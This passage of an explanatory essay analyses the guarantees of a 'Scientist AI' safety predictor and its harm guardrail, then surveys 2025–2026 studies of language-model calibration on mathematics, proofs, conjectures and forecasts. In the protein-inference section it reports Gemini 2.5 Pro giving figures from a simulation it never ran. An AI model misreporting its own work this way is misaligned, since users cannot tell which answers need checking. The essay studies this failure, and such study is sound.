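A predictor that cannot compute the digits should answer 10%, which is calibrated and has the lowest squared error of the three constant answers. But at ρ = 0.5 it fails on every claim that is true, because its answer is below 25% while P_n is 1. If it continues to answer 10%, it does not meet the definition. The answer of 50% does, although its squared error is much larger. (If P_n itself gave each claim 10%, both answers would pass.)

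To be accurate in the paper's sense, a Predictor must be epistemically cautious and must also approach P_n, which answering 50% forever does not do. But the proof that Q becomes cautious already assumes this convergence. Whenever Q fails to be cautious at level ρ, it differs from P_n by more than ρ/2, and the assumption implies that such large differences become rare. Requiring caution therefore adds nothing to requiring convergence. The definition also gives no reason to prefer 10% to 50% before Q has converged.

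With an uninformative predictor, this guardrail would err toward allowing harm. The guardrail withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α. A predictor that always answers 50% gives the same probability of harm whether the system releases the answer or withholds it. The increase is therefore zero, so for any positive α the guardrail never withholds an answer.

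The paper also guards against such a predictor by requiring the training objective to give enough weight to questions about harm, where the predictor would differ greatly from P_n. But the paper's main safety theorem concerns predictors whose errors fit together to cause harm. It explicitly excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to a lack of data or computation, such as answering 25% instead of 41% in the reactor example.

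According to the paper, Q could also satisfy the definition of epistemic caution while its hidden layers contain deductions that its answers do not reveal. For example, a network could contain enough information to settle L and still answer 50% when asked about it.

### Margins and abstention

In an appendix to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio's team answer the general objection that exact Bayesian inference is intractable. They say their accuracy guarantees apply given enough data and computation. Until there is enough of both, in their view, users should allow a margin for error, and the system should abstain when its uncertainty is large and the stakes are high. They also expect the Explainer to reduce errors while the system answers a question.

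If Q is within δ of P_n and lies between l + δ and h − δ, then P_n lies between l and h. Suppose the margin δ is 5 percentage points and the engineers want the ideal probability of an explosion to be below 30%. They should go ahead only if Q is below 25%.

This rule is sensible when δ is small and known, but unfinished calculations can make δ very large. If P_n is omniscient and Q gives a mathematical claim 50%, the error is 50 percentage points, which no useful margin can cover. In the reactor example, an answer of 41% is wrong by 14 percentage points if L is true and by 33 if L is false.

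A margin that covers both possibilities would also be needlessly strict. Suppose the engineers would accept any probability of an explosion below 60%. With a margin of 33 percentage points, they could go ahead only if Q were below 27%, so an answer of 41% would stop them. Yet the finished answer will be 55% or 8%, both of which they would accept. The system could show them this by reporting separate answers for L true and L false.

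To abstain, the system needs a way to tell when its uncertainty comes from a lack of computation. It may answer 50% about tomorrow's coin toss because P_n is 50%, and 50% about a remote binary digit of pi because it has not computed the digit. More computation would help only with the digit.

Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, does not separate the two cases when applied directly to these answers. For a yes-or-no question, it is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and falls to 0 bits as the probability approaches 0% or 100%. In the reactor example, the entropy of the answer about the explosion rises from 0.977 bits when L is open to 0.993 bits when someone proves L, even though the calculation is then complete.

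The 2026 paper takes a better approach by asking Q about P_n itself. The statement "P_n gives an explosion a probability below 30%" is a mathematical claim about the prior and the dataset, so it is either true or false. Any uncertainty Q has about it must come from a lack of computation, and the paper uses Q's entropy on such questions to measure that lack. In the reactor example, if P_n is omniscient, Q should give the statement a probability of 30%, because P_n's probability of an explosion is 8% if L is false and 55% if L is true. Once someone settles L, Q's probability for the statement should move to 0 or 1.

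A system that could do this reliably would tell the engineers that the probability of an explosion is 41%, and that there is a 70% chance that further computation would raise it to 55%. But the system also needs good probabilities for such statements about P_n, and calculating the correct answers for training may be as hard as calculating P_n. Researchers could test the method on problems small enough to compute P_n exactly, but it may be less accurate on larger ones. The paper leaves quantifying computational uncertainty to future work. It also suggests developing an explicit estimate of Q's error in predicting harm, so that the guardrail can adjust its threshold.

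The system can also do more of the computation before it answers. The design allows the ordinary code around Q to run programs or search databases, provided that this improves the answer to the current question and does not train Q to influence the world. Q can then use the result as part of the context x. For the reactor, the code might search for a proof or refutation of L. There is a 30% chance that L is false. If it is, the risk falls to 8% and the rule against a tenfold increase in the odds no longer forbids the higher pressure.

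According to the paper, its framework assumes that withholding an answer is the safer choice. Withholding makes sense when a reactor can keep running at its old pressure until the search finishes, but a doctor who has to choose a treatment tonight may not have a safe way to wait.

### What logical induction would change

The 2026 paper requires the training objective J to be zero at P_n and positive everywhere else. This identifies the best predictor but does not rank the others, so it does not determine whether 10% or 50% is the better answer about the remote digits of pi. Training on recorded digits with a squared-error loss would favour 10%, but that preference comes from the choice of loss, not from the requirement on J.

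The logical induction criterion of Garrabrant and colleagues applies to predictors that have not finished their calculations. If no efficient method can predict the digits, the criterion requires the predictor's answers to tend to 10%. A similar criterion for Scientist AI could specify what Q should answer about a lemma that P_n has already settled.

The logical induction criterion would also discourage separate averaging, because a logical inductor's probabilities come to match what it expects its later probabilities to be. Over an endless series of reactor-like questions, a predictor could not keep answering 25% while expecting its later answers to average 41%, if an efficient program can generate the questions. But the criterion would still allow an answer of 25% for any particular reactor, since it permits errors on any finite number of questions.

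Logical induction would not determine how much prior weight T1 and T2 should have, or provide a way to turn a question in ordinary language, such as whether a treatment is harmful, into a statement that a deductive process can settle. A practical version would also need a much faster algorithm than the one Garrabrant and colleagues describe.

Using the predictor as a guardrail also makes its calibration harder to check. The calibration theorems for logical inductors compare prices with the answers that eventually arrive. If a guardrail blocks the higher pressure, nobody learns whether the reactor would have exploded, so there is no answer to compare with the prediction. The system can still check its record on mathematical claims such as L, because their truth does not depend on what the engineers do. A good record on those claims would support the 70% it gave to L, but not the 80% and 10%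 that the theories themselves give to an explosion.

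## How well calibrated are present language models on mathematical and computational questions?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can state how confident they are in a mathematical answer. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that on hard questions their stated confidence is usually too high, in one case by about 50 percentage points.

Most tests of language models on mathematics measure the models' confidence in their own answers or proofs, whereas a logical inductor estimates the probability that a given statement is true. These can differ widely, since someone may be 99% sure that a published theorem is true but only 5% sure that their own attempted proof of it is correct.

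### Confidence in short answers

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of 2,500 hard questions in mathematics, the sciences, the humanities and other fields, with short answers that are easy to check. For each question, the model gives an answer and its confidence in it, from 0% to 100%.

To calculate the calibration error, the testers group the answers by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the proportion of correct answers:

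calibration error = √(sum over groups of (group's share of answers) × (proportion correct − average confidence)²).

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on half the questions and gets 40% of them right, then gives 60% on the other half and gets 20% right. The gaps are 50 and 40 percentage points, and the calibration error is about 45 points.

The original tests found high calibration errors for every model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025) put the errors of most models above 70%. It also points out that calibration error does not measure how often a model makes things up. A model that always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of 0 if all its answers are wrong and 100% if they are all right.

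Some of the measured error came from mistakes in the exam. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts check all the questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the status of the other 689. They then tested eight models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. Their main results give calibration errors for seven of the eight:

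| Model | Accuracy, original | Calibration error, original | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 40 | 46.8% | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 33.4% | 45 | 43.3% | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 55 | 38.8% | 46 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 56 | 36.4% | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 56 | 48.2% | 49 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 66 | 38.2% | 57 |
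| Grok 4.1 (fast reasoning) | 19.9% | 73 | 29.0% | 63 |

The corrections reduced all seven calibration errors by 7 to 10 points, because a confident correct answer looks like overconfidence if the answer key is wrong. On the questions whose wording or answer changed, GPT-5.2's error fell from 63 to 28 points. But errors across the whole exam still ranged from 32 to 63 points. Gemini 3 Pro was slightly more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 on the corrected exam, but its calibration error was 17 points higher.

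These figures combine all subjects, so they do not show how well calibrated the models are on mathematics alone. About 37% of the mathematics questions that failed the experts' first check had an invalid answer in the key.

The difficulty of the exam may explain part of the overconfidence. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models on a range of tasks. The models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A model whose confidence changes too little with difficulty would show this pattern. For example, if its confidence was always 70%, it would be overconfident on tasks where it got 30% of answers right and underconfident on tasks where it got 95% right.

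### Confidence in written proofs

A proof in ordinary prose is harder to check than a short answer. In *TCSAlgBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to prove 398 theorems from 138 papers that two computer science conferences had accepted in 2026, and to state their confidence in each proof. GPT-5.5, which was also one of the tested models, judged each proof in three separate runs, and a proof counted as accepted if it passed at least two of them.

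The effort setting in the table controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model and effort | Proofs accepted | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 12.1% | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 15.6% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 18.1% | 10.8 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 10.1% | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 10.8% | 19.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 2.0% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra high | 2.3% | 2.0 |
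| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum | 1.8% | 2.5 |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the smallest errors, but it failed on about 98% of the theorems, so stating 0% confidence every time would have been off by only about 2 percentage points on average. As Yang and colleagues note, the low errors do not show that the model could tell which of its proofs were good. GPT-5.5 would have had a smaller error if it had stated 0% every time, which suggests that it was overconfident.

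The labels also depend on the judges. One of the paper's authors checked ten proofs the judges had accepted and found all of them correct, but this check does not show how often the judges reject correct proofs.

All 398 statements come from published papers, so nearly all are presumably true. A well-calibrated version of GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore assign an average probability close to 100% that the theorems are true and about 18% that its own proofs are correct. The test measured only its confidence in its proofs.

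### Forecasts of success on open conjectures

In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, half of them little known and half moderately well known (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). The model estimated its chance of settling each one, then worked on them for about three weeks with access to the internet, computing tools and parallel copies of itself.

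Khaitan and colleagues removed eight conjectures that someone had already settled before the forecasts, and five with faulty formulations. The forecasts for the remaining 87 implied about 54 successes, but the model settled nine:

| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average forecast | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
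| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The average squared error was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by answering 50% every time. Still, the forecasts were useful for choosing which conjectures to try. In a random pair of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, the settled one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70.

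According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model often mistook a plausible reduction for a complete proof. For example, it assigned a 90% probability to a conjecture about minimal surfaces but could only reduce it to a set of inequalities it could not prove. A Scientist AI that overrated the steps of a proof sketch would make the same kind of mistake.

The model's choice of conjectures may have exaggerated the problem. A list of conjectures that the model rates at 50% or more will include many of its overestimates and leave out its underestimates, so its forecasts for someone else's list might be more accurate. But a well-calibrated forecaster would do well even on a list it chose itself, because about 55% of the conjectures it rated at 55% would be true.

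The sample is also small, and some successes were linked, since one argument settled two related conjectures and another settled three. All nine solutions have proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but some proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library does not yet contain.

The outcome in this study is whether the model settled a conjecture within a few weeks. The 78 conjectures it failed to settle may be true or false, so the results don't measure how well it would judge the truth of those conjectures.

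### Dutch book tests

In other studies, researchers do ask models for the probability of a given statement, but mostly about politics, markets or science. They check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, instead of waiting to find out which statements are true.

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, wrote 517 uncertain claims with the help of GPT-4o, each with a negation, a more specific version and a more general version. They tested seven models from 2024, using 100 of these sets for GPT-4o and 400 for each of the others. When they asked the models directly for probabilities, the sum of the probabilities for a claim and its negation differed from 100% by more than 10 percentage points in 72% of cases on average, and in 59% of cases for GPT-4o.

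The models gave the more specific claim a lower probability in only 58% of cases, and the more general claim a higher one in 72%. Freedman and Toni counted equal probabilities as failures. The probability axioms allow equal probabilities, but they argue that the more general claim in their dataset always covers a real possibility that the more specific one excludes.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in the answers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. They used 30 groups of questions about future events, ten to test whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation added up to 100%, ten to test whether harder thresholds got lower probabilities, and ten to test whether two wordings of the same claim got the same probability.

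When each question was asked in its own conversation, more than half the groups contained a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. For example, Gemini gave a probability of 35% to China blockading or quarantining Taiwan before September 2026, and 88% to China not doing so. A bookmaker could sell Gemini a ticket on each claim for a total of $1.23, pay out $1.00 and keep 23 cents.

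When Filbry and colleagues asked the related questions in a single conversation, Gemini's rate of violations fell to 10%, and Gemma had one violation in 30 groups. But a model that can see its earlier answer of 35% only has to subtract it from 100%. The improvement shows that the model can apply the rule, but not that it would give the same 35% in another conversation.

Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation as a violation, even one percentage point. They also used a setting that makes a model's answers vary at random, so some violations may only reflect this variation. Still, the same variation affects someone who relies on a single answer. A language model may give a different probability in every conversation, while a logical inductor has one price for each sentence on each day.

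### Measuring incoherence as a profit

A 1-point inconsistency is usually less serious than a 23-point one, so *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures the profit a bettor could guarantee from a group of related forecasts.

They imagine a market that starts at the model's probabilities and changes its prices as the bettor trades. If the bettor moves the price of a claim from p to r, the bettor's profit in dollars is

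log r − log p if the claim is true, and log(1 − r) − log(1 − p) if it is false.

Suppose a model gives 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation. The bettor moves these prices to about 45% and 55%, which add up to 100%, and makes about 1 cent whether or not the claim is true. In general, if the model gives the claim a probability p and its negation q, the largest profit the bettor can guarantee is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

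This is zero when p + q = 1. The same gap gives a larger value when the probabilities are near 0% or 100%. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by 10 points, but they allow a sure profit of almost 6 cents.

Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of 1 cent or more as a violation. They tested OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, on questions from prediction markets and questions based on news articles. It violated the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 1 in 58% of the market cases and 52% of the news cases. If one claim implies another, the implied claim must be at least as probable, and o1-mini violated this rule in 27% of the market cases and 18% of the news cases.

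Consistent models also tended to forecast better, but the relationship depended on the rule. The best indicator was how much a model violated the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) must equal P(A and B). Across the models, these violations had a correlation of 0.92 with squared forecasting error on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the rule that P(A) and P(not A) must add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. A model can satisfy this negation rule by answering 50% to everything, but those answers violate the conditional rule, since 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%.

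Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that replaced a model's answers with the bettor's improved prices. This made its forecasts more consistent on the rules they used for the adjustment, but did not reliably make them more accurate or more consistent on other rules.

#### How this differs from the logical induction criterion

The arbitrage measure checks for a sure profit from a few forecasts made at one time, using relations between the questions that the tester already knows. The logical induction criterion concerns unlimited gains over an endless series of prices. Any finite record of prices is compatible with it, so o1-mini's violations alone could not show that the model fails the criterion.

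The criterion also covers errors that the arbitrage measure misses. Suppose a model gives 50% to each claim that a remote digit of pi is a 7, and 50% to its negation. No set of bets on such a pair guarantees a profit, so the arbitrage measure for each pair is zero. But if the digits are pseudorandom, a logical inductor could not keep giving these answers, because its probabilities for such claims converge to 10%.

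### Questions that a calculation settles

Filbry and colleagues also ran a test in which calculation alone determines the right probabilities. They invented classes of proteins and gave the model the starting probabilities, the exact distribution of each class's properties, and the results of some experiments, then asked it for the probability of each class. They compared its answers with a Bayesian calculation, which plays the role that P_n plays for Q in the Scientist AI design.

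In one example with four equally likely classes and one measurement, the correct probabilities were 96.7% for the first class, 3.3% for the third and about 0 for the others. Without written reasoning, Gemma 4 31B assigned 64.3% and 35.7% to the first and third classes. When it could reason step by step, it gave exactly the correct probabilities.

A harder version had no exact formula, so it required numerical simulation. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but had no way to run code. It reported results from a simulation it had not run, and gave 84.7% to a class whose correct probability was about 26%. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it gave 0% to two classes whose correct probabilities were about 16% and 26%, contrary to Cromwell's law. With access to Python, the model wrote a correct simulation, and all its probabilities were within 1.5 percentage points of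 the reference values.

This is close to the case of a predictor that knows its theories but has not worked out what they imply. Without Python, the useful answer would have been a rough estimate with a warning that the calculation was unfinished. Gemini instead gave precise figures that looked final, so a user could not have seen that they needed checking.

### What these studies leave unmeasured

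None of these studies asks models how probable mathematical statements are and checks the answers against the truth, and none asks for probabilities about what programs will output. The results on proofs and conjectures cannot replace such tests, because a model may judge its own proofs badly and still be good at recognising true statements, or the reverse.

Researchers could run such a test without open conjectures by choosing programs at random, asking the model for the probability that each one stops within a million steps, and then running them. They could limit the model's reasoning so that it cannot simulate the programs. To test for coherence as well, they could ask about the opposite claim in a separate conversation.

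### Does longer reasoning help?

In the protein test, reasoning made the probabilities more accurate because it let the models finish the calculation. The evidence is less encouraging for questions that reasoning does not settle.

In Yang and colleagues' results on proofs, more effort improved two models' proofs without consistently improving their calibration. As GPT-5.6 Sol's effort rose from high to extra high to maximum, the proportion of its proofs that were accepted rose from 12.1% to 15.6% to 18.1%, while its calibration error fell from 11.7 to 4.3 and then rose to 10.8. GPT-5.5 had slightly more proofs accepted at the higher setting, but its calibration error also rose slightly. Each setting had only one calibration run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

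Freedman and Toni found little benefit from asking the 2024 models to think step by step. With this instruction, the probabilities given to a claim and its negation missed a total of 100% by more than 10 points in 73% of pairs on average, compared with 72% without it. Michael and colleagues report that reasoning models give more nuanced confidence estimates, which could help users tell good answers from bad ones even if average confidence stays too high.

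### Training with a proper scoring rule

A scoring rule penalises a forecaster based on the probability it stated and what turned out to be true. The rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. Squared error is proper, so a predictor that knows only that 10% of remote digits of pi are 7s does best to answer 10% when asked whether a particular remote digit is a 7.

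The absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome is not a proper scoring rule. If a model believes its proof has a 10% chance of being correct, stating 10% gives an expected penalty of 0.18, but stating 0% gives only 0.10, so the model scores better by exaggerating. A test that counts only correct answers gives the model no incentive to state its confidence honestly.

In the conjecture study, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra could have scored much better under a proper rule by stating lower probabilities. Its squared error was 0.351. The error would have been about 0.093 if it had stated 10% for every conjecture, and about 0.083 if it had replaced each forecast with the success rate the table gives for that range. Lowering its confidence would therefore give most of the possible improvement, without any better mathematics. However, these corrections use hindsight and might not suit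 another list of conjectures.

All these studies tested existing models and did not train them with such a rule, so they do not show how much that training would help. *CALIBER* (2026) is about calibrating a model's confidence both before and after it reasons. Any method that uses a scoring rule needs questions with known answers to compare with the forecasts. Theorems and short computations can supply these, but a model that learns from them may still be badly calibrated on open conjectures.

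The choice of scoring rule also matters for rare dangers. Suppose the correct probability of an accident is 1% and a model states 0.1%. Squared error penalises this mistake only a hundredth as much as stating 59% when the correct probability is 50%. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, is −log of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, and it penalises the two mistakes about equally. Training with the logarithmic score therefore gives a model a much stronger incentive to estimate small risks accurately than training with squared error does.
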